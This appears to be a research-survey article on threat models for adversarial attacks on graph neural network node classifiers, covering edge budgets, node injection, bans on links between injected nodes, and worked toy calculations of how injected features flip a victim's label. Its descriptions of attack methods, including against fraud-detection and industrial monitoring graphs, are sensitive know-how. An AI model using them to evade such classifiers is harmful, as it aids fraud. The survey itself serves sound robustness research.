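# Constraints on attackers in graph adversarial attacks: edge budgets, no links between injected nodes, and protected neighbours

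## How graph classifiers work and what an attacker may change

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that classifies the nodes of a graph, such as the accounts in a social network or the papers in a citation database. It uses each node's own features and those of nodes within a few steps of it. An attacker can make small changes to the graph that cause the model to mislabel chosen nodes. Research on these adversarial attacks starts from a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. Its rules can include a limit on the number of edges the attacker may change or add, a ban on edges between the fake nodes the attacker adds, and a requirement that nodes near the attacked ones keep their predicted labels. *Cluster Attack* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2021) imposes all three. How much each rule restricts the attacker depends on how the model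 turns edges into predictions.

### From features to labels

A graph with n nodes has an adjacency matrix A, an n-by-n table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. A second table, X, holds each node's features as a row of numbers. In node classification, a small share of the nodes have labels, and the model predicts the labels of the rest. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) lists Cora, a citation network and standard test set, as having 2,708 nodes, 5,429 edges, 1,433 features per node and seven classes.

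A GNN does this in layers. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, write one layer as

$$H_u^{(k)} = \sigma\big(W_k \cdot \rho(\{H_x^{(k-1)} : x \in N(u) \cup \{u\}\})\big)$$

where N(u) is the set of neighbours of node u, and the starting values H⁽⁰⁾ are the features. The function ρ merges the values of u and its neighbours, by a mean or a sum for instance. The layer then multiplies the result by a matrix W, which the model learned in training, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ. The literature calls this message passing, after a scheme in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) that covers at least eight earlier models. The models differ mostly in how they merge. The graph convolutional network (GCN), still a usual target in attack papers of 2026, weights each neighbour by the number of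 edges at both ends. GraphSAGE, which *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017) introduced, keeps the node's own value apart from the merged value of its neighbours and joins the two end to end.

Graph classifiers get much of their information from the edges, so an attacker who can change edges can change much of what a prediction depends on. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 79.8% accuracy for a two-layer GCN and 55.9% for a two-layer network given the same features but no edges.

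The first layer gives each node information from its immediate neighbours. By the second layer, those neighbours already carry information from their own neighbours, so a two-layer model uses information only from nodes within two hops. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, use this limit to make their attack, Nettack, fast. To score a candidate edge, they only need to update the two-hop neighbourhood of the node under attack.

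### A graph small enough to compute by hand

In a small example graph with four nodes, the attacker wants to change the label of the victim node v. Node v has edges to a and b, and b also has an edge to c. Each node has one feature, with value +1. The model has two layers, and each layer replaces every node's value with the mean of its own value and its neighbours' values. The model assigns a node to the second class if its final value is negative, and to the first class otherwise.

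| Node | Mean over | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | v, a, b | (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 | 1 |
| a | a, v | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 | 1 |
| b | b, v, c | (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 | 1 |
| c | c, b | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 | 1 |

On the clean graph, every value stays at +1 because the mean of ones is one, so the classifier puts all four nodes in the same class.

The two-hop limit shows up once the features are left as letters. After the first layer v holds (v + a + b)/3, a holds (a + v)/2 and b holds (b + v + c)/3. The second layer takes the mean of these three, which gives v the final value

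(7v + 5a + 4b + 2c)/18.

So c, which is two steps from v, has a weight of one ninth in the prediction for v. If c's feature fell below −8 while the others stayed at +1, v would change class even though v's own feature and edges were unchanged. Node a would keep its value of +1, because it is three steps from c.

The toy model leaves out the learned weights and the nonlinear function. *Meta-learning optimizes predictions of missing links in real-world networks* (2025) uses the same mean over a node and all its neighbours, but includes both of those parts. Dropping the nonlinear function is also common practice in the analysis of attacks. Zügner and colleagues do so in the stand-in model on which they plan their changes, where the final scores become a weighted sum of features much like the one above. In a trained network, however, the weights determine how far a feature pushes a node towards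 one class or another. The toy numbers show the direction of an effect and roughly how it depends on the number of neighbours, but they don't estimate how easily an attacker can fool a real model.

### Modification and injection

Since v's value depends on a, b and c, an attacker can choose where to act. Zügner and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which alter the victim itself, from influencer attacks, which alter only other nodes. Their example of an influencer attack is a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change the label of an account he does not control.

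A modification attack adds or removes edges between existing nodes, or changes their features, but keeps the same set of nodes. An injection attack leaves the existing nodes, their features and the edges between them unchanged, and adds fake nodes, called injected nodes, whose features and edges the attacker chooses. In the toy graph, an injected node has the feature −t, where t is above zero. The more a rule hinders the attacker, the larger t must be before v turns negative.

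Researchers usually justify studying injection on the grounds that attackers often lack permission to change existing data. Lan and Yuan point out that someone who can open new accounts often can't edit the records of old ones, and *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) likewise attributes the recent turn to injection to the impracticality of changing existing edges. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any modification budget, there is an injection budget no larger that does at least as much damage. Their result applies to GNNs without the nonlinear function, provided that no node is isolated and both kinds of attacker play optimally. In the proof, wherever the modification attack would add an edge between u and some node x, the injection attack instead adds a new node, links it to both u and x, and sets its features so that the model's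 output at u is the same. The attacker can then tune those features further.

The comparison depends on what each budget counts. In this theorem, the injection budget is a number of nodes and the modification budget is a number of changes. Each substitution uses two new edges where the original modification used one, so if both budgets counted edges, the same construction would need twice the budget.

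### Where each rule bites

An injection attack enlarges the adjacency matrix. With the original nodes listed first and the injected nodes after them, the new matrix has four blocks:

$$A^{+} = \begin{bmatrix} A & B^{T} \\ B & A_{\text{inj}} \end{bmatrix}$$

The upper-left block is the original graph. The lower-left block, B, has one row per injected node and one column per original node, and records the edges between the two groups. Its transpose Bᵀ is in the upper right because edges have no direction. The lower-right block records the edges among the injected nodes. If the attacker adds two injected nodes to the toy graph and links both to v, B has two rows and four columns, with a 1 in v's column in each row. The only thing left to specify in the lower-right block is whether the two injected nodes share an edge.

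An edge budget limits how many ones the attacker may add to or remove from the adjacency matrix. In a modification attack, it applies to the upper-left block. In an injection attack, that block is fixed, so the budget applies to B, and also to the lower-right block if the threat model allows edges between injected nodes. The budget can limit the total over the graph, the ones in a column of B (new edges at one existing node), or the ones in a row of B (edges at one injected node).

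The ban on edges between injected nodes sets the lower-right block to zero and does not affect B. Lan and Yuan set this block to zero "to maintain stealthiness", but their experiments inject only one node per attack. The block's only entry is then that node's edge to itself, so the ban has no effect there.

The requirement about neighbouring nodes restricts the model's outputs rather than a block of the adjacency matrix. For every protected node, meaning an untargeted node near the victims, the model must predict the same label on the enlarged graph as on the clean one. In the toy graph with a and b protected, v must end below zero while a and b must not, even though averaging carries v's value into both. Checking this requirement takes the model as well as the graph. The set of graphs the attacker may produce, called the perturbation set, therefore differs from one model to the next, whereas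 under the other two rules it does not depend on the model.

### When the attack happens and what the attacker sees

In an evasion attack, the model trains on the clean graph, and the attacker then alters the graph on which it makes predictions. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph before the model trains on it. Both modification and injection attacks can be of either kind. For injection, *PEANUT* (2026) lists NIPA as a poisoning attack and TDGIA as an evasion attack.

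Researchers have disagreed about whether evasion or poisoning deserves study. In 2018, Zügner and colleagues argued that evasion with a frozen model is unrealistic for the standard node-classification task, because the nodes to classify are already in the graph during training, so changing them changes the training data. Chen and colleagues prefer evasion, because a defender who only ever sees a poisoned graph has no clean graph to compare it with. Good training accuracy doesn't show that the graph is clean either. When they trained a GCN on Cora with random labels, its training accuracy was still close to 100%.

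The choice between evasion and poisoning seems to matter less for very small attacks than the argument implies. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) tested each altered graph twice, first on the already trained model (evasion) and then after retraining the model on the altered graph (poisoning). With a budget of one change on Cora, Nettack made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of the target nodes under evasion and 33.5% under poisoning. All seven attacks tested did better after retraining, by between 0.7 and 4.8 percentage points. These results cover one dataset and one model at the smallest possible budget, so they are weak evidence about heavier poisoning.

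Threat models also specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and the labels. A black-box attacker knows neither, and can at most query the model and read its answers. Ngo and colleagues define a grey-box attacker between these, who has the training data and labels and uses them to train a substitute model. Papers use these terms differently. Chen and colleagues describe the same kind of attacker, with the graph, the training labels and a substitute model, but call the setting black-box. The attacker's knowledge matters for the rule about protected nodes because a white-box attacker can compute whether a neighbour's label will flip, while an attacker with only queries has to use some of them to find out.

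### What a constraint is for

Authors justify these rules in several ways, and the word "unnoticeable" often has to cover more than one of them.

A constraint may describe what a real attacker could do. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) restricts its attacks to edges because, in a bank's fraud-detection system, an attacker could plausibly stage fake transactions, which are edges, but could hardly change a customer's recorded age, which is a feature. Evidence for such a claim has to come from outside the model, from what a platform permits and what fake accounts cost.

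A constraint may also be meant to keep the victim's true label unchanged, since an attack exposes an error only if the original label is still correct. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm et al., 2023) found that the usual definitions assume the victim still belongs to its original class in every graph in the perturbation set, almost always without saying so. Suppose an attack replaces all the citations of a physics paper with citations of biology papers. A model that then classifies the paper as biology may be correct.

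A third purpose is to avoid detection by a person or program that looks for tampering. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025), an attack on GNNs that work together with language models, keeps the number of injected nodes low for this reason. Zügner and colleagues thought a budget might not be enough, so they also restricted Nettack with statistical tests. Its changes must roughly preserve the graph's degree distribution (how many nodes have one edge, two edges and so on) and must not give a node an implausible combination of features.

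With images, one rule can serve both of these last purposes, hiding the attack and preserving the true label. If each pixel changes only slightly, a viewer notices nothing and still sees a cat. Nobody can take in a graph of thousands of nodes at a glance, so evidence that a rule serves one purpose is not evidence that it serves the other. Chen and colleagues give a simple example in which shuffling the features among the nodes leaves the degree distribution unchanged but gives the graph an entirely different meaning. A test of the degree distribution would not detect this change. Conversely, a single added edge may leave the victim's true class unchanged and still be the one edge in the graph that any filter would flag.

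The remaining purpose is to make attacks comparable. If one method may change five edges and another ten, their success rates can't be compared directly. A rule for this purpose need not be realistic, as long as it is the same for every method. Lan and Yuan, for example, give every method in their comparison one injected node and one edge per target. Even with the same edge budget, two papers can report different success rates because one picked easier targets. Ngo and colleagues ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks and eight defences under one protocol, and found that the choice of target nodes and the training of the attacked model could completely distort the results. Most earlier papers had followed Nettack in picking some targets by how confidently the model classified them and others at random. This tends to leave out nodes with many edges, which are harder to attack.

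## Edge budgets and how much they let an attacker do

Papers use "edge budget" for at least four different counts, and an attack that stays within one can far exceed another.

### Four ways to count

Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack (2018) a global budget, which is a limit Δ on all the changes in the graph taken together:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i}|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}| \;+\; \sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}| \;\le\; \Delta$$

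Here A′ and X′ are the adjacency matrix and the features after the attack. Each edge fills two entries of the matrix, one for each direction, and the condition u < v ensures that it is counted only once. The formula gives feature changes and edge changes equal weight. In the Cora-ML citation data, a feature records whether a word occurs in a paper's abstract, so adding one word uses as much of the budget as adding one citation. The injection attacks below count edges separately and limit features in other ways.

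A local budget limits the changes at each existing node. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, give every node i its own limit, which amounts to

$$\sum_{j}|A_{ij}-A'_{ij}| \;\le\; \Delta_i \quad \text{for every existing node } i.$$

In an injection attack, the sum is the number of ones in node i's column of B, the block for edges between injected and original nodes.

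A degree cap limits the rows of B, one for each injected node. With n original nodes, the version in Ju, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks*, is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} B_{ij} \;\le\; \beta_e \quad \text{for every injected node } i.$$

As written, the sum covers only original nodes, so an edge between two injected nodes would not count toward the budget. The algorithm is stricter because it stops after βₑ edges in total, including those between injected nodes.

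Finally, a threat model can cap the new edges at each victim:

$$\sum_{i} B_{iv} \;\le\; \delta \quad \text{for every victim } v.$$

This constraint limits the same column sums as a local budget, but only for the victims. The attacker may still add many edges to a victim's neighbours. Cluster Attack sets the limit δ to 1, the tightest useful value.

### The same total in different places

Cora has 5,429 edges and an average degree of about four, and a global budget of 5% allows 271 edge changes. An attacker who can modify any edge could make all 271 changes to the edges of one node, nearly 70 times the average degree. Or the attacker could remove all four edges from each of 33 average nodes and replace them with four new ones. If a local budget of two changes per node also applied, the 271 changes would have to involve at least 271 nodes, because each change counts toward the limits of both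 nodes the edge connects.

In an injection attack, limiting the edges added to each existing node does not limit the edges on each injected node, or vice versa. One injected node with edges to 271 different nodes satisfies a local budget of one, since each existing node gains a single edge, but the injected node's degree would be enormous for Cora. With a cap of four edges per injected node, the attacker needs 68 injected nodes to use all 271 edges, but all 68 can link to the same victim, which then gains 68 edges.

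Global and local budgets are equivalent when there is one victim and the attacker may change only that victim's edges, as in Nettack's direct attacks. Gosch and colleagues point out that local limits were already well studied for attacks on single nodes, but that no attack on many nodes at once had enforced them. They considered the resulting perturbation sets far too permissive, since the number of edges an attacker could change was often a hundred or more times the average degree.

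Their example overstates the budget, apparently because it counts each edge once in each direction. They put 5% of the edges in Cora-ML, a citation graph related to Cora, at 798 changes, against an average degree of 5.68. *GANI* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) lists 7,981 edges for Cora-ML, and 5% of that is 399. This is about 70 times the average degree, which is still enough to rewire whole neighbourhoods. The edge total used to calculate the percentage can also vary. *GANI* keeps only the largest connected part of Cora, which has 5,069 edges, so 5% there is 253 changes instead of 271.

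Gosch and colleagues were concerned about adversarial training, a defence in which the model trains on graphs that an attacker has just altered to fool it. With m labelled nodes, model parameters θ and a loss ℓ that measures the error at each node, the training problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\tilde{G}\in\mathcal{B}(G)}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i,\,y_i\big)$$

where 𝓑(G) is the perturbation set. The budget therefore shapes the model as well as the test. If the set includes graphs in which a node's neighbours are all new, training rewards the model for relying less on neighbours, even though they are a large part of why one uses a GNN at all.

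In one experiment on Cora, Gosch and colleagues trained a model against an attacker with a budget of 100% of the edges. The trained model behaved much like a network that ignores edges, and its accuracy stayed almost constant under attack. They attribute this mainly to the training labels, which carried information about the clean test nodes that the model could memorise. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, but it does show that a model can be perfectly robust when it no longer needs the graph.

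Their alternative, an attack called LR-BCD, enforces both a global and a local limit while targeting many nodes at once. On Cora-ML, with the test nodes hidden during training, they report a fourfold gain in robustness over standard training, measured by how much accuracy falls under attack. They also changed the model and the test protocol, so it is hard to say how much the local limits contribute.

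### How papers choose the number

*Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the injection attack NIPA and based its budget on the average degree of the clean graph. Later papers have either kept that basis or disputed it. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025) scales the budget of its attack, MonTi, to the group of fraudulent nodes that the attack tries to pass off as honest. *Single-Edge Node Injection Threats to GNN-Based Security Monitoring in Industrial Graph Systems* (Liang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) allows each injected node only one edge in its attack, SEGIA.

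| Attack | Edge budget | What it limits | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack (2018), Zügner and colleagues | Victim's degree plus two, shared with feature changes | Total per victim | Nodes with many edges are harder to attack |
| NIPA (2019), Sun and colleagues | Number of injected nodes times the average degree | Total over the graph | The attacked graph keeps a similar density; too few edges would leave injected nodes isolated |
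| GA2C (2022), Ju and colleagues | Average degree | Each injected node | Injected nodes should blend into the original topology |
| GANI (2022), Fang and colleagues | Degree of a randomly chosen original node, at most twice the average | Each injected node | Many new nodes with the same degree would stand out |
| MonTi (2025), Choi and colleagues | Number of injected nodes times the smaller of the victims' average degree and a share of the graph's average degree | Total per group of victims | Groups differ in size and structure; very large budgets make attacks easy and conspicuous |
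| SEGIA (2026), Liang and colleagues | One | Each injected node | Industrial networks restrict new connections, and a low degree attracts less attention |

Nettack's budget grows with the victim's degree so that victims don't escape just because they are well connected, which is a different kind of reason from most of the others. Scaling the budget this way makes results easier to compare across victims, but it doesn't make the changes hard to notice. For a victim with four edges, the rule allows six changes, enough to remove all four and add two others. The rule doesn't establish whether the node would still belong to its original class after such changes.

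If an attacker using NIPA adds a share r of new nodes and gives them the average degree, the number of new edges is 2r times the number of existing edges. Injecting 10% more nodes therefore adds 20% more edges. Using the average degree was meant to keep the density similar, but at 10% injection it raises the average degree of the whole graph by about 9%, because most of the new edges also add to the degrees of old nodes. At 1% injection, the rise is about 1%. Sun and colleagues found that 10% injection on Cora raised the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, from 0.397 to 0.463. They kept r at or below 10% because they thought more injected nodes would be easy to notice.

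GANI addresses a different weakness of the average-degree rule. For each injected node, the attack picks an original node at random and copies its degree, so common degrees in the clean graph are also common among the injected nodes. It caps the copied degree at twice the average so that a new node can't inherit the degree of a hub. Because the cap lowers only the high draws, the injected nodes have fewer edges on average than NIPA's. Fang and colleagues plotted the degree distributions after injecting 1%, 5% and 10% of new nodes, and found them similar to the clean ones. This supports their reason for the rule as far as degrees are concerned.

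MonTi's rule has two steps. Let s be the number of nodes in the group of victims plus their immediate neighbours, and s̄ its average over all groups. Let d_T be the victims' average degree and d̄ the average degree of the graph. Then the number of injected nodes m and the total number of edges η are

$$m=\max\big(1,\operatorname{round}(\rho\,\min(s,\bar{s}))\big),\qquad \eta=m\cdot\max\big(1,\operatorname{round}(\min(d_T,\,\xi\,\bar{d}))\big)$$

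where ρ and ξ are constants that the experimenters choose for each dataset. On GossipCop-S, a graph of news articles, they set ξ to 0.1. That looks strict, but the graph has 3.87 million edges among 16,488 nodes. A tenth of its average degree is about 47 edges per injected node, so proportional budgets leave a great deal of room in a dense graph.

MonTi can also divide the total edge budget unevenly among injected nodes and use some of it for edges between them. When Choi and colleagues fixed each injected node's share, the misclassification rate on GossipCop-S fell by only 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points across three fraud classifiers.

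SEGIA's reason for limiting edges comes closest to describing a real attacker. A rogue sensor on a segmented factory network might manage to talk to one gateway and nothing else. But the rule limits only the edges of each injected node, and Liang and colleagues inject many nodes in their main experiments. They add 2,099 nodes to a graph of 10,494 and use the same proportion, 20%, on two other graphs. That is twice the largest share Sun and colleagues tested. SEGIA still adds few edges in total compared with rival attacks. On ogbn-arxiv, a large citation graph, it adds 33,869 edges, whereas an earlier attack called CANA adds 474,166 for the same number of injected nodes. Using many nodes with few edges would help an attacker who can create accounts easily but has difficulty adding edges. A factory that has to approve every new device would stop such an attack early.

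### What a larger budget buys

Sun and colleagues poisoned a GCN's training graph with increasing numbers of injected nodes and measured the model's accuracy. Each injected node added the average node degree to the edge budget.

| Injected nodes, as a share of the original | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| 1% | 70.1% | 79.0% | 82.4% |
| 2% | 68.1% | 78.4% | 81.0% |
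| 5% | 66.3% | 74.6% | 76.5% |
| 10% | 62.0% | 69.8% | 69.0% |

On Citeseer, the first 1% causes a large share of the damage, a drop of 7.2 points, while the next 9% causes a further drop of 8.1. The decline on Pubmed is steadier. Edges and nodes increase together in these runs, so their effects can't be separated.

A second set of runs varied the average degree of the injected nodes from 3 to 10 on Citeseer and Cora, and accuracy fell sharply as the degree rose. Sun and colleagues explain that a node with more links has more chances to do harm. This is plausible, but their total edge budget is the number of injected nodes times the average degree, so going from 3 to 10 also more than triples the number of new edges. It remains unclear whether 100 nodes with ten edges each would do more harm than 333 nodes with three.

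Ju and colleagues came closer to separating the budgets. Their attack, GA2C, which later papers call G²A2C, has one limit on the number of injected nodes per victim, another on edges per injected node and a third on features per injected node. It is an evasion attack on a GCN, and it stops as soon as the victim's label changes. With edges and features at the dataset averages, the number of injected nodes had the largest effect:

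| Injected nodes per victim | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| 1 | 62.6% | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 66.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 51.8% | 57.1% | 52.8% |

The limit on edges per injected node had the second-largest effect. Accuracy fell below 50% on Citeseer when that limit was doubled, and on Cora when it was raised to two and a half times its original value. The feature limit had the smallest effect, and raising it beyond one and a half times the average brought no further gain.

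Even with only three injected nodes, these attacks are large relative to the victim's own degree. The average degree in Cora is about four, so three nodes can bring up to twelve new edges, three times as many as an average victim already has. All of these edges are used to change one victim's label, though some may connect to other nodes.

GANI's results, also from 2022, suggest how much a stricter choice of degrees might weaken an attack. With 5% injected nodes, a GCN's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.3% on Cora and from 85.4% to 80.8% on Cora-ML. NIPA had brought Cora-ML down to 74.6% with the same share of nodes. The smaller edge budget may not explain the whole difference, because NIPA also chooses the training labels of its injected nodes and may link them to one another. Fang and colleagues could not include NIPA in their comparison because its official code was unavailable. They ran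 an adapted version of Nettack, which had twice GANI's edge budget because of the links it started with. It only reduced accuracy on Cora to 81.8%, so GANI had a larger effect with half as many edges because it used them better.

Nettack's experiments show more clearly that the effect of a budget depends on which edges the attacker may change and how well the attacker chooses them. On Cora-ML, a GCN classified 90% of the victims correctly on the clean graph. Direct attacks with a budget of the victim's degree plus two reduced this to 1% after retraining, while adding random edges to nodes of other classes, with the same budget, reduced it to 61%. When Nettack could alter only five nodes in the victim's neighbourhood, and not the victim itself, the model classified 67% correctly.

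The 2026 results for SEGIA show that even one edge per injected node can be enough for a strong attack. Liang and colleagues tested it against GNNGuard, a defence that weakens or removes edges between dissimilar nodes, and FLAG, which trains the model on altered features. Under GNNGuard, SEGIA raised the misclassification rate from 20.1% to 75.9% on ogbn-products (a graph of products that customers buy together), from 18.4% to 75.7% on a Reddit graph, and from 29.1% to 73.5% on ogbn-arxiv. Under FLAG, the rates after the attack were between 79% and 84%. These results don't show that one new edge is enough to change one label, because without a limit on edges per victim, several injected nodes can attach to the same target.

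On undefended models, Liang and colleagues compared SEGIA with QUAGIA, a 2025 attack that is allowed to use several edges per injected node. With 1% injected nodes on Cora, average accuracy was 0.877 under SEGIA and 0.956 under QUAGIA (lower means a stronger attack). With 5%, the two were almost equal, at 0.818 and 0.815. QUAGIA was ahead at 5% on a second version of Cora, and SEGIA was ahead on Pubmed. Some of these scores are well above the clean accuracy of 81.5% that Ju and colleagues report for a GCN on Cora, so they may be relative to a clean score, and the ranking of the attacks is more informative than the scores themselves.

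### Why victims with few edges fall first

The toy graph from earlier makes the effect of one edge easy to calculate. The attacker links a single injected node s, with feature −t, to v, whose existing neighbours are a and b. After the first layer v holds (3 − t)/4 and s holds (1 − t)/2, while a and b remain at 1. The second layer takes the mean of these four values:

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{3-t}{4}+1+1+\frac{1-t}{2}\right)=\frac{13-3t}{16}$$

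This is negative, and v changes class, when t exceeds 13/3, or about 4.33.

Now suppose that v has d neighbours instead of two, all with features of +1. The same calculation gives a threshold of

$$t>\frac{2d^2+7d+4}{d+4}$$

The attack succeeds at t = 2.6 against a victim with one neighbour, at about 6.1 against one with three, and at about 19.6 against one with ten. When the victim already has many neighbours, each extra one raises this threshold by about two. The clean neighbours dilute the injected node's influence twice, once in the victim's first-layer value and again when the second layer takes its mean.

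The degree of the injected node matters too. If s has edges to v and to three distant nodes, all with features of +1, its first-layer value becomes (4 − t)/5, because the three other neighbours pull it back towards the clean class. The threshold for v rises from 4.33 to about 7.9. The effect is similar in a GCN, where an injected node with one edge has about 1.6 times the first-layer weight of one with four edges, for the same victim. A strict degree cap therefore limits the attacker less than the number of edges suggests, since each injected node reaches fewer victims but affects each one more strongly.

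In 2018, Zügner and colleagues found that Nettack worked almost as well on victims with many edges as on those with few. After the attack, 0.3% of victims with one to five edges kept their correct label, compared with 5% of victims with more than a hundred. But the budget was the victim's degree plus two, so the attacker could make 152 changes against a victim with 150 edges and only five against a victim with three. Well-connected victims were still slightly harder to misclassify, despite these larger budgets. GANI's search for good links also suggests that nodes with few edges are easier to attack. It linked its injected nodes mostly to such nodes, and the attacked graphs contained fewer of them afterwards.

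The difference is much clearer with a fixed budget. Liang and colleagues also ran SEGIA on two dense graphs of Amazon products, where the average degree is above 30. Under GNNGuard, the misclassification rates were 8.4% and 6.3%, compared with 73% to 76% on their sparser graphs. They explain that a single edge is a small fraction of a well-connected victim's neighbourhood, as in the toy graph. But these datasets differ in more than degree, and the attack worked about as well on ogbn-arxiv, which has an average degree of 14.7, as on ogbn-products, which has an average degree of 3.7.

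Comparing victim groups of different sizes can be misleading when the budget depends on group size. Choi and colleagues divided the fraud groups in GossipCop-S by s, the number of victims and their immediate neighbours. MonTi raised the misclassification rate of one fraud model, CARE-GNN, from 48.0% to 58.7% for groups with s up to 10, and from 55.0% to 98.7% for groups with s above 1,000. They conclude that large gangs are a particular threat. However, their budget rule lets the attacker inject exactly one node for a group with s up to 10 and more for the large groups, so part of the difference may come from the budget.

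### What an edge can carry

In the toy graph, one edge was always enough if t was large enough. The number of edges only determined how extreme the injected features had to be. With two injected nodes linked to v but not to each other, v holds (3 − 2t)/5 after the first layer, and the second layer brings it to

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{3-2t}{5}+1+1+2\cdot\frac{1-t}{2}\right)=\frac{18-7t}{25}$$

The threshold is now 18/7, or about 2.57, down from 4.33. With k injected nodes of this kind it is

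$$t>\frac{k^2+7k+18}{k^2+5k}$$

which gives 2 for three nodes and 1.25 for ten. It approaches 1 as k grows but never reaches it. If the threat model limits every feature to the range between −1 and +1, then no number of injected nodes that link only to v will change its class. Without a limit on features, the attacker needs just one. An edge budget by itself therefore says very little about how much an attacker can do.

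This exact limit may not hold for a trained network, because the network may respond to combinations of features that no clean node has, even if each value is within the normal range. Still, the trade-off between edges and features is a good reason to check a paper's limits on both. Nettack uses binary features, and its test for implausible combinations limits which ones it can add. GANI gives each injected node the average number of nonzero features and takes their values from clean nodes of one class. NIPA uses the average of all clean features plus random noise with a variance of one. Fang and colleagues object that most features in these datasets are zero, so the noise may dominate and make the injected nodes look unlike any real node. They also note that TDGIA, another widely used injection attack, has no limit on how many features it sets.

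SEGIA keeps injected features within a fixed range. On ogbn-products that range is −20 to 20, which is within the clean features' range of about −75 to 153, though a value of 20 could be unusual for a particular feature. In GA2C each feature is 0 or 1, which already limits the size of any single feature. That may be why its feature budget, which only limits how many features are nonzero, mattered less than the number of nodes or edges.

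## Whether a small edge budget keeps the victim's true label

A tight limit on how much each pixel can change preserves an image's true label, so a changed prediction is an error. Researchers applied this argument to graphs by limiting the number of changed edges instead. But a pixel can change imperceptibly, whereas the smallest change to a graph's structure is a whole edge. In 2018, Zügner and colleagues gave this as one reason why "unnoticeable" is harder to define for graphs.

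Suppose a victim has two neighbours, both of its own class. An attacker can replace this whole neighbourhood with three edits, two to remove the existing edges and one to link the victim to a node of another class. Nettack's budget, the victim's degree plus two, allows a fourth edit, which can add a second new neighbour and restore the victim's original degree. These four edits amount to less than 0.1% of the edges in Cora. Low-degree victims are common in Cora, where most nodes have five edges or fewer.

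### An artificial graph with a known best answer

On a real graph, we usually can't check which class an altered node belongs to. Gosch and colleagues, in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, therefore generated graphs for which they could calculate the most likely class of any node before and after an attack. They used a contextual stochastic block model, which builds a graph one node at a time. The model assigns each new node to one of two classes with equal probability and draws its features from a bell curve centred on the mean of its class. It then connects the node to each existing node with probability p if the two share a class and with a lower probability q if they don't.

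With 1,000 nodes, p = 0.63% and q = 0.15%, a node has on average 3.18 neighbours of its own class and 0.74 of the other, almost exactly as in Cora. Gosch and colleagues drew ten such graphs for each setting of the features and added 1,000 victims to each graph, one at a time.

In this experiment, the victim's "true label" is the class that the Bayes classifier picks, which is the most probable class given the victim's features, its edges and the labels of all the other nodes. No classifier can be right more often on average, but the Bayes classifier still makes mistakes, because some nodes happen to have features and neighbours typical of the other class. The "true label" is therefore not always the class from the coin flip.

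The model makes it possible to work out how much each edge counts. If both classes have the same number of nodes, and a victim has a neighbours of its own class and b of the other, the edges alone give odds for its own class of

$$r^{\,a-b}:1,\qquad r=\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}\approx 4.2$$

Gosch and colleagues prove that the fastest way to change the most likely class is to remove edges to the victim's own class or add edges to the other. Both kinds of edit divide the odds by the same factor r. For the victim with two neighbours of its own class, this gives:

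| Edits | Odds for the original class, from edges alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.8 to 1 |
| 1 | 4.2 to 1 |
| 2 | Even |
| 3 | 1 to 4.2 |
| 4 | 1 to 17.8 |

After two edits the edges no longer favour either class, and the third edit makes the other class more likely.

### Why informative features protect the label

The victim's own features are also evidence of its label, and editing edges doesn't change them. How strong this evidence is depends on K, the distance between the two class means divided by the standard deviation of the features. The best classifier that uses only features is right 50.8% of the time at K = 0.1, where the classes overlap almost completely, and 99.3% of the time at K = 5, where the graph can add little.

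For a victim whose features lie exactly at its class mean, the features multiply the odds by e^(K²/2). This factor is about 1.6 at K = 1, which shifts the odds as much as about a third of an edge, and about 90 at K = 3, as much as about three edges. The victim with two neighbours therefore changes class at the third edit when K = 1 and at the sixth when K = 3.

Gosch and colleagues tested whether a small edge budget keeps the victim's true label. They linked each victim to a given number of nodes of the other class and recorded how often the most likely class changed. They also tested budgets that depend on the victim's degree.

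| | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy from features alone | 59.0% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Best accuracy from features and edges | 90.3% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Class changed by 1 edge | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| By 2 edges | 31.2% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| By 3 edges | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
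| By 4 edges | 73.0% | 66.6% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| By as many edges as the victim's degree | 60.0% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| By the victim's degree plus two | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

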